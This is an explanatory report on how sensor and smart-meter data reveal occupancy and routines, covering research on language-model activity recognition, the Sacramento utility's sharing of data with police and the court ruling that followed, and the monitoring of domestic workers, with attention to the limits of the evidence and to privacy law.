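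Wang and Tague's method automates this with a factorial hidden Markov model, the kind of model used to separate a home's total power use by appliance. Each chain represents a person instead of an appliance, its states are rooms instead of power levels, and the counts replace the meter reading. To limit computation, the software updates one person's position at a time.

The method needs an office directory that links rooms to names, and earlier records of each person's movements that show how likely that person is to go from one room to another. In the data Wang and Tague used, from four people in a 14-room office building, between 52% and 71% of each person's moves started or ended at their own office. Two people who share an office may be much harder to tell apart.

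The study had data from ten days when all four people were present. The method was tested on each day after training on the other nine. With a count every second, it placed people in the right room about 96% of the time. With a count every 128 seconds, this fell to about 10%. In a separate test with 20 simulated workers and a count every second, accuracy was about 61%.

These results show that removing names from occupancy data doesn't make it anonymous, but the task was easier than it would be for most outsiders. Wang and Tague calculated the counts from records of where people really were, so the counts had none of the errors that real sensors make. Carbon dioxide readings could not supply one-second counts, because one person entering the example room raises the level by only about 8 ppm in the first minute. The task also required earlier movement records, which is a demanding requirement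 because anyone who has them has already tracked these people.

The 10% figure should also be read with caution, because Wang and Tague did not report how accurate it would be to guess that everyone is always in their own office. People tend to stay longer there than elsewhere, so that guess might well be right more than 10% of the time. The fall in accuracy shows that this method fails with two-minute counts, but it could still be possible to learn a good deal from such counts about where people are.

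### What residents read from their own homes

People can also interpret the curves by eye. *Guess the Data* (Kurze, Bischof and colleagues, 2020) was one of the first studies of this. Participants first explored simple live sensor data from their own home, then met in groups to interpret anonymised data from the participating homes. Some groups came from flats spread across a city, while others were relatives in one neighbourhood or residents of the same apartment block.

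According to Kurze, participants working alone and together used sensor readings to reconstruct what people had been doing. They exposed sensitive facts about others and used the readings as evidence against members of their own household, though most of the troubling uses began with good intentions.

The Simplications project, whose position paper by Kurze and Becker appeared earlier, repeated the exercise with more sensors. The German science news service idw published the results in a press release of 2 December, *Smart-Home-Sensoren verraten mehr über den Alltag, als Bewohnerinnen und Bewohner wissen* (2026). Eighteen volunteer households in and around Chemnitz kept the sensors for 10 to 14 days each, in two phases in 2024 and 2025. The researchers held 36 interviews and six group discussions.

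In the design Kurze and Becker describe, each household received a kit that measured temperature, movement, light, humidity, air quality and loudness. The kit stored its readings locally, and residents could view them on a tablet. Residents also had a booklet with a task for each day, and later tasks included moving the sensors. About ten days after the kits were removed, members of two or three households met to discuss anonymised extracts of the data. They tried to work out what had happened, which household the data came from and what the consequences might be.

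The study mainly found that light, temperature and humidity readings gave concrete clues to when people were home and what their daily routines were. idw quotes Albrecht Kurze, one of the project leaders, as saying that both participants and researchers were repeatedly surprised by how much the readings revealed. Neither the press release nor the Saxon brochure gives the share of guesses that were correct, so the study's accuracy can't be compared with the figures from Morgner and colleagues.

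The sensors also affected how people felt and behaved, and this didn't depend on anyone drawing correct conclusions from the data. A child whose bedroom was part of the study said it felt bad because the room was private and everything in it could be measured. According to Verbraucherzentrale Sachsen, one participant told the project that she became reluctant to open the fridge after it got a sensor because she didn't want to look greedy.

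A plausible conclusion can also be wrong. In an illustrative scene from the brochure, a man sees that the sensors recorded little movement and dim light during the evening, and tells his partner that she has been sitting around. She had been researching their next holiday on her laptop. He was right that she had sat still for hours, and a carbon dioxide sensor would only have confirmed it, but none of the sensors could have shown him why.

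### What an outsider could read

Residents know things that an outsider may not, such as which room each sensor is in, who lives there, who gets up first and which evening the neighbours came round. This knowledge can reduce the possible explanations for a curve from many to one or two. Kurze notes that even a little extra knowledge can turn a guess about when someone left home into an educated guess. A distant landlord may have much less of this knowledge than a relative or neighbour, so sharing readings with family can be more sensitive than sending them to a remote company.

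In the group discussions, people interpreted data from homes other than their own, which put them closer to an outsider's position. But they had lived with the same sensors for up to two weeks and knew that the data came from one of a few households. A stranger with readings from an unknown home, whose sensors were labelled only by number, would find the task harder.

Such a stranger could probably still recognise a regular working day. In the brochure's example, the hall warms up shortly before seven, the coffee machine's smart plug shows a burst of power, and the living room then stays quiet from eight until half past four. If this recurs from Monday to Friday, few other explanations fit. Anything that depends on knowing who was in the room is much less certain. Morgner and colleagues' classifier failed in unfamiliar rooms, which suggests that fine distinctions, such as reading versus laptop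 work, mostly cannot be made without training data from a similar room.

Some outsiders know part of what a resident knows. A landlord has the floor plan and the tenants' names, an employer has the office directory, and a smart-home app's maker has the room names that customers entered during setup. A label such as "Emma's bedroom" identifies both the room and the name of the person who uses it.

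## How language models turn sensor events into activities and routines

Room names such as "Emma's bedroom" help a language model as much as they help a human outsider. Developers train large language models mostly on text, which includes many descriptions of how people spend their days. If someone describes the sensor readings in words and names the rooms, a model can suggest what a person was doing, even with no labelled examples from that home. It can also produce a plausible account of the day that the readings hardly support.

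### The CASAS homes

Much of the research uses data from CASAS, a project at Washington State University that fits real homes with sensors and publishes the records. One CASAS collection covers 30 apartments, all but two with a single resident. Each apartment has an average of 46 sensors for motion, doors, lamps and temperature, and most of the records last about two months. Two other CASAS homes, Aruba and Milan, are common test cases. Aruba has one resident and 39 sensors, and its record covers 219 days and 11 kinds of activity.

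Each line of a record describes one event by giving the time, the sensor and its new state. A motion sensor that detects nothing adds no lines, so a night's sleep may take up fewer lines than ten minutes of cooking.

The records come with activity labels that serve as ground truth, but the labels have faults too. Researchers who used one of the apartments in 2024 found its labels inconsistent, vague and broken into short fragments. Before scoring anything, they merged similar labels, relabelled some quiet periods as "away from home" and dropped activities shorter than five minutes. Part of their ground truth was therefore their own interpretation of the same sensor data.

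### From a log to a prediction

This invented log covers a Tuesday in a flat with one resident.

| Time | Sensor | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 06:41:10 | Bedroom motion | On |
| 06:43:52 | Bathroom motion | On |
| 06:58:20 | Kitchen motion | On |
| 06:59:05 | Fridge door | Open |
| 06:59:31 | Fridge door | Closed |
| 07:21:44 | Hall motion | On |
| 07:22:03 | Front door | Open |
| 07:22:09 | Front door | Closed |
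| 17:48:30 | Front door | Open |

1. **Cut the log into windows.** A window can cover a fixed time, such as ten minutes, or a fixed number of events, such as 30.
2. **Describe each window in words.** For 06:55 to 07:05 the text might be: "Tuesday. Motion in the kitchen at 06:58. Fridge open for 26 seconds at 06:59."
3. **Label the activity.** The model answers "preparing breakfast". The log shows only that someone was in the kitchen and opened the fridge, and the model supplies "breakfast" because of the hour.
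4. **Summarise many days.** After a few weeks, the summary might be that on most weekdays the front door closes at about 07:20 and nothing moves until about 17:45.
5. **Predict tomorrow.** Tomorrow is a Wednesday, so the model predicts breakfast at seven and an empty flat from 07:20.

Real systems do the second step in different ways. *TRACE* (Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) summarises each minute by where the resident seems to be, what they have touched, and the temperature and humidity. If the last event came from an entrance sensor and no other event follows for three minutes, the summary places the resident outside the home. This rule would wrongly place someone outside if they signed for a parcel at the door and then sat down to read.

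The model in *DomusFM* represents an event by its object, room, sensor type, state and time rather than by a written sentence. A small language model turns the names into lists of numbers, which are similar for "stove" and "oven" and quite different for "stove" and "bed". The DomusFM model can therefore apply what it has learned about one kitchen to another where the sensors have different names.

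### What general knowledge replaces and what it invents

A comparison in *DomusFM* suggests how much labelling a language model can save. The paper tested Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, on windows of 30 sensor events, with no examples from the home. It reports weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores of all activities and gives common activities more weight. In the Milan home, Gemma scored 0.56. DeepCASAS, a conventional neural network trained on the home's own labels, scored 0.54 with 5% of the training data and 0.57 with 30%. In a second home, Gemma scored 0.48 and DeepCASAS scored 0.40 even with 30%.

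General knowledge was therefore about as useful as a sizeable share of the home's labels. Both homes come from public datasets that have been online for years, so Gemma may have been trained on some of this data, which would bias the comparison in its favor.

The same knowledge becomes a problem when it outweighs the evidence. Suppose that a person has lunch at home between noon and one on 40% of days. The kitchen sensor stays quiet for that hour on 5% of the days with lunch and on 70% of the days without. On a day when the sensor stays quiet, the chance that the person had lunch at home is

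$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.05}{0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.7} \approx 5\%$$

Every good method starts in some way from what people usually do, and this is reasonable. But a model that still outputs "lunch" when the sensor data point to another activity is describing an average person without using the sensor data.

### GPT-4 and a user without machine-learning skill

In 2024, researchers in Germany tested what a beginner could learn from a home's sensor log by using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They imagined an outsider who had obtained the log, perhaps from a leak, and wrote simple prompts by trial and error. They uploaded data from two CASAS apartments to the chat interface and repeated each experiment about ten times. Because ordinary smart homes seldom have very short-range sensors, the researchers removed these, leaving nine sensors in the first apartment and 20 in the second.

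| Task | Model and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Activities on one day | GPT-4, May 2024 | 14 of 24 hours right |
| Routine over one week | GPT-4, May 2024 | 11 of 70 entries right in the only usable report |
| Unusual events in a week | GPT-4, May 2024 | Both found in one apartment, only false ones in the other |
| Activities on the same day | GPT-4o, November 2024 | Much worse than GPT-4, with gaps and one-minute activities |
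| The same day, with a detailed prompt and labelled data | Both, November 2024 | Worse than GPT-4 with the simple prompt in almost all runs |
| A typical day, with no data at all | Both, November 2024 | Detailed and realistic days |

GPT-4 did less well than its 14 correct hours suggest. It was right that the resident slept until six, got up, had breakfast and relaxed in the evening, but it was wrong about every hour from noon to seven. It reported lunch and dinner although no kitchen sensor had responded at those times, and it missed a period when the resident was out. The researchers also tried other days while developing the prompt, and some gave worse results.

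The weekly routine was further from the data. In GPT-4's version, the resident left at seven, was away from eight until five and ate dinner at six. The entry for being away was scored as wrong on all seven days, including the weekend. The scoring may have been strict, since it also marked sleep at midnight as wrong every night. Still, the routine reads like an office worker's. Most of the other attempts produced no coherent week.

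GPT-4 did better with unusual events in the apartment where somebody had left a door open for over an hour and an office light on for more than ten hours. A short program can find both by measuring how long each state lasts, without any information about how people live.

The labelled data in the fifth experiment included the day that the models had to label, so a program could have looked up the answers. Neither model managed this, which suggests that they had trouble handling the file. The researchers suspect that the chat service cut off long inputs without notice. Models have since become far better at writing and running code, so this kind of failure is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with them today.

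None of the 2026 work described here repeats the six experiments with a newer model. The closest test is a baseline that Shi and colleagues ran with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model labelled activities directly from sensor observations in an unfamiliar home and reached a weighted F1 of only 0.31. A stronger model that first writes code to analyse the log might still do much better.

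### Specialised models and hybrids

The German researchers recommended combining language models with specialised machine learning, and the newer systems do so. *DomusFM* describes a model with 36 million parameters, more than half of them in the small language model that processes sensor names. The model first trains on unlabelled events by learning to match a window of events with a copy that has part of it hidden. The DomusFM researchers trained it on six public datasets, then adapted it to a seventh using a small share of that dataset's labels.

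With 5% of the training labels, its weighted F1 for activities was 0.72 in Milan and 0.76 in Aruba, compared with 0.54 and 0.71 for DeepCASAS. In the hardest home, it scored 0.38 and DeepCASAS scored 0.21. With 30% of the labels, it reached 0.92 in Milan.

The higher figures may overstate performance. Successive windows overlap by 29 of their 30 events, and *DomusFM* does not state whether the researchers separated training and test data by time. If they divided the windows at random, a typical test window would share well over half of its events with some training window at the 5% level, and all but one or two at the 30% level. The comparison with DeepCASAS is somewhat more reliable because both models were tested under the same conditions, although the larger model may have benefited more from the overlap.

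Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by holding out continuous blocks of 20 days. They also weighted every minute equally, so a mistake about a night's sleep affects the score much more than it would if each window of events counted once. Under these rules, DeepCASAS had a weighted F1 of 0.16 on the Milan data, compared with 0.54 to 0.57 in the *DomusFM* tests. The two studies also used somewhat different activity labels, but the gap is so large that their scores should not be compared.

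TRACE, a system built by Shi and colleagues, uses a language model to check the output of a conventional activity recogniser. The recogniser predicts an activity for each time window. The language model then receives ten minutes of these predictions and sensor summaries, along with a description of the home and the resident's habits. For each minute, it returns a label, the best alternative and a short reason. With a second prompt, the model smooths the labels by merging fragments and rechecking labels that don't fit the last half hour or the resident's routine.

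TRACE's extra reasoning brought no gain on the Aruba dataset, where TRACE was right for 85.9% of the time and DeepCASAS for 88.6%. On the Milan dataset, TRACE reached 54.0%, while none of the three conventional methods exceeded 17%. Extra reasoning seems to help mainly where the sensor patterns are ambiguous, but the smoothing it involves can erase short activities or move their boundaries.

Shi and colleagues then tried TRACE in a studio flat with 24 room sensors, without training it on data from the flat. Two people affiliated with the research team each lived there for about a day, wearing a wristband that recorded movement and heart rate, and described their routines in questionnaires. The table shows F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

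| Version | All activities, weighted | Work | Sleep | Relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 31 | 0 | 42 | 41 |
| Conventional recogniser alone | 34 | 0 | 67 | 26 |
| TRACE without the wristband | 51 | 44 | 68 | 31 |
| TRACE without the description of home and habits | 72 | 0 | 98 | 91 |
| Full TRACE | 80 | 44 | 98 | 93 |

The full score of 80 depends heavily on data from the wristband, which most outsiders would not have. With room sensors alone the score was 51, and that version still used the residents' own account of their habits. The study also covered only two people and about 50 hours of data, which is too little to show how TRACE would perform in other households.

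Running such a system privately is easier with a smaller model. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Qwen3-32B, an open model that can run on local hardware, the weighted F1 fell only from 81 to 78 in a single run. Qwen3-32B scored 38 without its step-by-step reasoning mode, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 22. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, might narrow this gap. Cumin, Er-Rahmany and Chen applied it to activity recognition in homes in 2026. A distilled model would probably also reproduce the assumptions about how people live in the larger model's answers.

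The model in *DomusFM* is small enough to run on a cheap mini-PC, where it labels a window of sensor events in about ten milliseconds. Gemma took about eight seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. A home hub could therefore do this kind of analysis without sending data to a cloud service, and anyone with a copy of the log could do it on a laptop.

### Predicting the next activity and the next day

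*Evaluating Few-Shot Temporal Reasoning of LLMs for Human Activity Prediction* (Doctorarastoo, Flanigan and colleagues, 2026) tested the last step of the process on the Aruba home, using gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without further training. The model was given the dataset's activity labels rather than sensor events, so the test assumes that every earlier step was done correctly.

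Each time the resident finished an activity, the model received the day and time, the last three activities with their durations, and short descriptions of the resident and the rooms. It also received zero to ten examples of similar past moments. It then predicted the next activity and how long it would last. To predict a whole day, the researchers fed each prediction back in as if it had happened.

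With no examples, the model predicted the next activity correctly 49.4% of the time. Accuracy was 52.8% with two examples and 51.9% with ten. The average error in duration was 39.6 minutes without examples and 34.9 minutes with one. The paper also reports that 61.8% of predictions made without examples had both the right activity and a duration within 15 minutes of the truth, but this can't be correct as defined, because only 49.4% had the right activity.

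Doctorarastoo and colleagues compared whole predicted days with real ones using dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two timelines to match them as closely as possible, then counts the minutes that still differ. The model's predictions differed from the real day 12% to 15% of the time, compared with 27% for a statistical baseline based on the resident's own history of moving from one activity to another.

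This baseline was easy to beat because it chose each activity at random in proportion to its past frequency. If cooking follows waking on 70% of mornings and something else follows on the other 30%, always predicting cooking is right 70% of the time, while choosing at random in those proportions is right only 58% (0.7² + 0.3²). A better test would compare the model with the resident's most typical day. The stretching also penalizes too lightly a prediction that has activities in the right order at the wrong time, and somebody who wants to know when a home will be empty needs the right time.

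Doctorarastoo and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned how daily life is structured, since examples hardly improved its daily sequences. That is plausible for a resident with regular habits. But even without examples, the model was still given information about this person, namely the three latest activities and a description that could include habits drawn from earlier observations.

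*DomusFM* tests prediction from sensor events more directly. Its model forecast which sensors would respond in the next 30 events, and how often, but not in what order. With 5% of the training data, it reached an F1 of 0.57 in Milan, compared with 0.45 for Gemma without examples. Thirty events in Milan cover at most a few minutes, so the task is closer to predicting that someone in the kitchen will stay there than to predicting the next day's activities.

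The model also grouped similar windows without labels. One group in the Milan data contained windows from different days with repeated movement around the bed at midday, which the model's developers describe as "Moving in the bedroom around noon". Such patterns are specific to a particular home, so a language model could not have supplied them from general knowledge. Finding a whole daily routine would take longer windows or a second round of analysis.

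### Separating the log from the typical day

A model can produce a correct label or a realistic timeline without using the sensor data. For example, most people are asleep at three in the morning, so the label "asleep" is usually right for any home at that hour.

In the first GPT-4 experiment, a fixed guess that anyone sleeps until six, gets up and has breakfast by nine, and relaxes from seven to ten in the evening would have got 12 of the same 14 hours right. The other two hours were in a late-morning block that GPT-4 labelled only "various activities". The guess has the benefit of hindsight, and GPT-4 may have taken some of its times from the log, but the result can be explained without assuming that it did.

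In the sixth experiment, the researchers asked both models to describe a day without giving them any sensor data, and showed the answers beside the real day. They did not report how many hours the models got right this way, so we can't tell how much the sensor data contributed to the 14 hours identified correctly with it. They concluded that the models seemed to rely too much on background knowledge and to ignore the sensor data.

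A proper control would change the log and see whether the answer changes with it.

| Change to the test | Answer based on the log | Answer based on a typical day |
|---|---|---|
| Provide no log | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy hardly changes |
| Substitute another home's log | Describes the other home | Stays much the same |
| Move every event eight hours later | Sleep and meals move too | Sleep stays at night |
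| Delete all kitchen events | Cooking disappears | Dinner stays at six |
| Test someone who works nights | Finds sleep by day | Finds sleep by night |

Suppose a model labels 70% of hours correctly with the resident's log and 62% with logs from other homes. The resident's log adds eight percentage points, and the model reaches the other 62 without any data from this resident's home. Shuffling the days within one home tests whether the model uses the events of a particular day. If accuracy stays the same when Tuesday's log replaces Thursday's, the model has learned the household's habits but not what happened on Thursday.

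Households with unusual hours are the most informative about whether a model is using the log, because their log differs from a typical day. Mistakes about these households are also the most likely to be hidden by an average. If 90 of 100 households keep ordinary hours, a model that always describes an ordinary day will be wrong about the other ten but still score well overall. Telling the model about a person's job can help. In the sixth experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-4o also wrote convincing descriptions of a baker's day and a shift worker's day. But if the job information is out of date, the model may describe the routine of a job the person has left.

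Shi and colleagues ran part of such a control by removing one source of information at a time. Without the sensor summaries, the score for "leaving home" fell from 76 to 6. Without the residents' description of their home and habits, it fell only to 68, so these detections came mainly from the door and hall sensors. The score for "work" fell from 44 to 0 without the description. The flat had only one table, where people both ate and worked, so the sensors could show that someone was at the table but not whether they were working.

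Using such a description is legitimate, and an outsider who knows a resident's habits will do the same. But TRACE might then label an afternoon of card games as work if the resident normally works at that hour. Both participants followed their usual habits, so the study did not test how TRACE handles a day that departs from the description.

The missing tests would take little effort, since anyone with a public dataset and access to a current model could shift the times or swap the logs. Homes whose records have never been online would be better still, because a model trained on the Aruba data might have partly memorized the answers. Until researchers report such tests, a language model's account of someone's day should count as evidence about that person only where it differs from an ordinary day and the log supports the difference.

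### Dozens of room sensors and one meter

All of these results come from homes with several sensors, and most used dozens. Aruba has 39, the studio flat had 24 and a wristband, and one of the homes in the *DomusFM* tests has 236. Even the reduced apartment in the GPT-4 experiments had nine, in known places. A line such as "kitchen motion, on" includes the room because whoever installed the sensor recorded it, whereas a 2,000 W rise on an electricity meter doesn't show which room it came from.

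An outsider using the same approach with a single meter would first have to separate the total reading into individual appliances and then describe their use in words. If that text included false kettle detections, like those in Ombiro's tests, a language model could easily report that someone had made tea, which would be believable at seven in the morning.

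## How utilities, police, employers and householders have used such data

From about 2014, police in Sacramento, California, obtained the names and addresses of customers who used a lot of electricity, and treated high use as a possible sign of illegal cannabis growing. They did this without using a language model or separating out the use of individual appliances. In November 2025 a county court ruled that the electricity supplier had broken state privacy law by answering police requests for this information. The case papers describe how a guess from meter data can lead officers to visit someone's home.

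### The Sacramento programme

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District (SMUD) is a publicly owned electricity supplier with about 650,000 customers. According to its *Opposition to Petitioners' Verified Writ of Mandate* (2025), SMUD's staff work with hourly readings, which the meters send every four hours. A revenue protection unit searches these readings for signs of electricity theft, and it also answered police requests.

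According to City of Sacramento's *Opposition to Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2025), a police captain devised the programme with SMUD after a rise in violent crime and building hazards connected with illegal growing. From July 2023 it worked like this:

1. About every three months, a civilian employee of the police asked SMUD, one zip code at a time, for every residential customer who had used at least 2,800 kWh in the previous month.
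2. SMUD sent back names, addresses and monthly totals.
3. The police deleted addresses outside the city and returned the list.
4. SMUD checked which of the remaining homes used electricity in 12-hour or 18-hour cycles, and sent the police a final list of those.
5. Officers generally sent a warning letter to homes that had used less than 8,000 kWh, giving the customer 30 days to correct any violation. For homes above 8,000 kWh, or where they had dealt with the owner or tenant before, they investigated further and sought a search warrant if they found probable cause.

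The cycles match growers' lighting schedules. Young cannabis plants commonly get 18 hours of light a day and mature ones 12. Hourly readings can show these cycles, because a lamp that runs for 12 hours raises about 12 readings in a row. To use 2,800 kWh in a 30-day month, the lamps alone would have to draw about 7.8 kW on a 12-hour cycle or 5.2 kW on an 18-hour one.

Some earlier requests were cruder. In a log of evidence agreed with the city, EFF (2025) lists an October 2015 form on which the county sheriff's office asked about "any power wattage use over 5,000 watts" in one zip code. Two days later, city police asked for homes using more than 5,000 kWh in two other zip codes. An oven and a tumble dryer running together can exceed 5,000 W for an hour, but using 5,000 kWh in a month takes an average of nearly 7,000 W day and night. The sheriff's office may have meant kilowatt-hours.

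### What high use does and doesn't show

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group whose lawyers represented the people who sued, reports that SMUD gave police more than 33,000 tips about high-usage households over a decade. That count is EFF's own and doesn't come from the court's order. EFF also reports that the threshold fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. The city says this was because growers had switched to more efficient equipment and were escaping detection.

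A lower threshold catches those growers but also flags many more ordinary homes. An average American home uses roughly 900 kWh a month, so 2,800 kWh is about three times the average. A large home could exceed 2,800 kWh in a cold month with 900 kWh of everyday use, 300 kWh of car charging and 1,800 kWh for a heat pump averaging 2.5 kW. According to EFF, SMUD analysts acknowledged that air conditioning, heat pumps or house size could explain high use. One analyst admitted to using 3,500 kWh the month before.

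The threshold alone is therefore weak evidence. If one home in 1,000 has an illegal grow and one ordinary home in 100 uses more than 2,800 kWh, the threshold would flag about ten ordinary homes for each grow, even if it caught every grow.

Checking for 12-hour and 18-hour cycles should remove many of the innocent homes, since few households use power in such regular blocks. It won't remove all of them, because air conditioning that runs from late morning until bedtime can look like a 12-hour cycle, and so can heating that a thermostat turns down overnight. The check also came too late to protect anyone's privacy. SMUD had already sent the police the name and address of every high user in the zip code, including those later ruled out.

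The city argued that it had no other effective way to find illegal grows early, and cited an expert report that nearly 97% of its investigations into them began with SMUD data. This percentage shows how heavily the police relied on the data, but not how many of the flagged homes contained cannabis. It would be high for any police unit that mostly used the data to choose which homes to investigate, even if the data were poor.

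Alfonso Nguyen, one of the plaintiffs, says his high electricity use was innocent. He uses a wheelchair and lives with his elderly mother, and EFF attributes the high use to a spinal injury. In an account published by EFF, he described two visits by sheriff's deputies, who had no warrant either time. On the first visit, a deputy pushed past him and searched the home. Nguyen (2025) told the court in *Declaration of Alfonso Nguyen* that this search "revealed nothing". On the second, deputies told him that SMUD had reported high electricity use, accused him of growing cannabis and threatened to arrest him.

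According to Nguyen, the deputies mentioned SMUD's data only on the later visit. The evidence that meter data led to the threat of arrest is therefore stronger than the evidence that it led to the search. SMUD denied that any of the petitioners had experienced the searches or data sharing they complained of.

### SMUD's defence

SMUD mainly argued that it had no choice, because California law requires a publicly owned utility to give usage data to police on request. It said it did not want to share the data. It also said that customers consent to this sharing through its terms of service, and that anyone who objects can have an analogue meter for a set-up fee of about $145 and $14 a month.

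Few customers have taken that option. By SMUD's figures, about 700 homes have traditional meters, while some 750,000 meters (99.9%) are smart. The fee may deter some customers, and others may not have seen the privacy policy, which they reach through a link on the bill. Having a smart meter is therefore weak evidence that a customer has made a decision about police access.

SMUD also argued that hourly readings are too coarse to raise privacy concerns. It said the petitioners' expert, Stephen Wicker, had held throughout his career that readings more than half an hour apart don't invade privacy, and had changed his view for this case. The research described earlier doesn't support a half-hour threshold, since hourly readings still gave useful evidence of occupancy and household size. SMUD's argument is stronger for the data the police received, since a monthly total with a note about cycles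 reveals little about when a home is empty.

SMUD also said in its defence that nobody can be certain what causes a pattern of use without seeing the equipment, and that explanations of a pattern are "deductive guesses". That is consistent with the evidence on separating appliances in unfamiliar homes. But it is hard to reconcile with the tips, because such uncertainty is a good reason not to send police a list of suspects.

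The parties disagree most sharply about ethnicity. EFF says that more than 85% of the city's fines for cannabis growing went to owners of Asian descent, that an analyst avoided searching homes in a mostly white neighbourhood, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one list. SMUD called the discrimination claim all but abandoned. It acknowledged a 2017 email in which an employee described suspected growers as Asian, but said the employee was corroborating a tip that had already done so. It questioned whether a similar text message was genuine and said there was no evidence of institutional bias. The city says an employee removed customers' names before officers saw the final list.

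SMUD added that smart meter data can't reveal race, as Wicker had conceded. But the lists it sent included names, from which anyone could guess at a customer's background. The court decided claims about privacy law and unreasonable searches, not discrimination.

### The ruling and its aftermath

The case depended on the phrase "ongoing investigation" in a California statute, which lets a public utility disclose customer data to a law enforcement agency in connection with such an investigation. SMUD's request form already had the phrase printed on it. According to EFF, the court ruled that regular requests covering whole zip codes were not an investigation when no report or other evidence suggested that a crime had taken place.

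The ruling is narrower than EFF's description of an ended "dragnet" might suggest. Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) limits the violation to answering requests that were both made on the pre-printed form and repeated cyclically by zip code. The judge rejected the claim under the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, and found for the city on both claims. The court's *Preemptory Writ of Mandate* (2026) then ordered SMUD to stop producing such lists without an ongoing investigation, and to report within 60 days on what it had done to comply. SMUD can still answer a request about a particular suspect.

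City police made their last request in November 2024, two years after the lawsuit began and a year before the ruling. According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), SMUD said it would "happily comply" with the ruling and was grateful to be relieved of labour-intensive requests.

Sacramento Municipal Utility District (2026) then asked the court to strike some of the costs the petitioners had claimed. EFF and its co-counsel asked for about $2.09 million in fees and nearly $20,000 in costs, with a hearing set for 24 April 2026. A search found no record of an appeal or of the fee hearing's outcome.

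### What the law covers

The city of Naperville, Illinois, replaced its residents' meters with smart ones that recorded electricity use every 15 minutes, and a residents' group sued. In 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that collecting these readings was a search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The court reasoned that someone who compares the readings with the typical patterns of appliances can learn what is happening inside a home.

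The federal appeals court in Chicago still allowed Naperville to collect the data, because the city was running an electricity grid and not looking for crimes. The court warned that it might decide differently if the city took readings more often or police could get them more easily. Naperville's policy was to require a warrant or court order before giving data to police. SMUD's practice was quite different, but a California trial court isn't bound by the Chicago court's decisions, and California courts had earlier found no reasonable expectation of privacy in a home's total electricity use.

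EFF's objection to the Sacramento ruling is that SMUD searched hourly data for the police, even though it gave them totals rather than the hourly readings. If a court considers only the data police receive, a utility can do the revealing analysis itself and give them a single word such as "suspicious".

The California statute, section 8381 of the Public Utilities Code, partly closes that gap. It deals mainly with disclosure and doesn't stop a utility from analysing its own customers' readings. But the Sacramento writ covers names and addresses as well as consumption, so disclosing a list of suspected growers would violate the writ even if no readings were attached. The section places duties only on the utility and, as the city pointed out, doesn't restrict the agency that requests the data.

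The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identifiable person. This normally includes a household's meter readings, because the supplier can link them to a customer. Routines inferred from those readings fall under the same rules, because the regulation's definition of profiling includes automated predictions of a person's behaviour, location or movements. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice also held that data can receive the stronger protection for sensitive information even when they reveal such information only indirectly, which could matter for inferences about health.

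| | Naperville decision | California, section 8381 | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Public bodies, including city-owned utilities | Publicly owned utilities | Companies and most public bodies |
| What it permits | Collecting 15-minute readings to run the grid | Disclosure with consent or under a legal exception | Use for a stated purpose with a legal basis, such as a contract or consent |
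| Whether it covers inferences | Yes, as the reason for calling collection a search | Mainly covers disclosure | Yes, if they concern an identifiable person |

The GDPR doesn't cover police investigations, which come under a separate EU directive and national laws, so whether a European force could request lists like Sacramento's would depend on the country. The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activity, which excludes much of what partners and relatives do with each other's data.

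Britain, which has kept its own version of the GDPR, is considering a central store of household energy data. *Smart energy data must put consumers first* (Collins-Daniel, 2026) explains that outside organisations could use aggregated data but would need the bill payer's consent for data from an individual household. The Centre for Sustainable Energy, the charity that published the article, supports this rule. The rule protects the bill payer better than it protects a lodger or partner, whose routines also show in the readings.

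### Employers and the people who work in homes

Domestic workers are in a similar position, because the household that employs them chooses the devices. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 nannies, carers, cleaners and other domestic workers in the UK. The study is only indirect evidence about coarse sensors, because it concerns cameras and smart speakers with AI features, which record far more than a thermostat does.

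Some of the paper's findings depend more on event logs than on images. Workers feared that employers would use motion or crying-baby alerts to measure how quickly workers responded, and would consult the log in disputes about the quality of care. A motion sensor and a door contact could produce a similar log. One nanny found a previous worker's data still stored on a smart speaker and wondered whether the system was also saving her habits and routines.

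In the most serious account, a live-in nanny said she saw a colleague slapped after their employer saw on camera that the colleague was using her phone. When the employer later demanded the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once, frightened by the violence rather than by the camera.

Workers often couldn't object. Some feared losing their job, their visa or future placements, and described agencies that sided with employers and contracts that mentioned only "CCTV" or didn't mention cameras at all. Others saw benefits. One said footage could settle a disagreement with a child about what had happened, and another felt completely safe in a house with more than 20 cameras. The study by He and colleagues relied on the workers' own accounts, without interviewing employers or inspecting devices, so it shows these workers' experiences and fears but not how common they are.

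Much simpler sensors have caused disputes in offices. In January 2016 the *Daily Telegraph* put devices under its journalists' desks in London to detect whether anyone was sitting there. Managers said the aim was to save energy, but they removed the devices the same day after staff and the journalists' union objected. In 2022 Northeastern University in Boston put occupancy sensors under graduate students' desks, then withdrew them after students pulled many of them out. Because a desk usually belongs to a known person, a sensor that records only "occupied" or "empty" comes close to recording that person's working hours. Both disputes were about being monitored without agreement, and neither began with an employer punishing someone over the readings.

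### Partners and relatives

Control over devices is often unequal within families too. He and colleagues interviewed one worker who lived in a home where only her father could manage, delete or share the camera recordings. The German studies showed that relatives can also use readings from much simpler sensors against each other.

Domestic abuse through home devices is well documented, but most documented cases involve devices that do more than sense. In 2018 the *New York Times* reported that survivors, lawyers and shelter workers had described abusers using phones to change thermostats, lights and door codes, or to watch and listen. Stephenson and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that survivors struggle to detect and stop such abuse because the devices are hard to understand, ownership is shared and legal support is weak.

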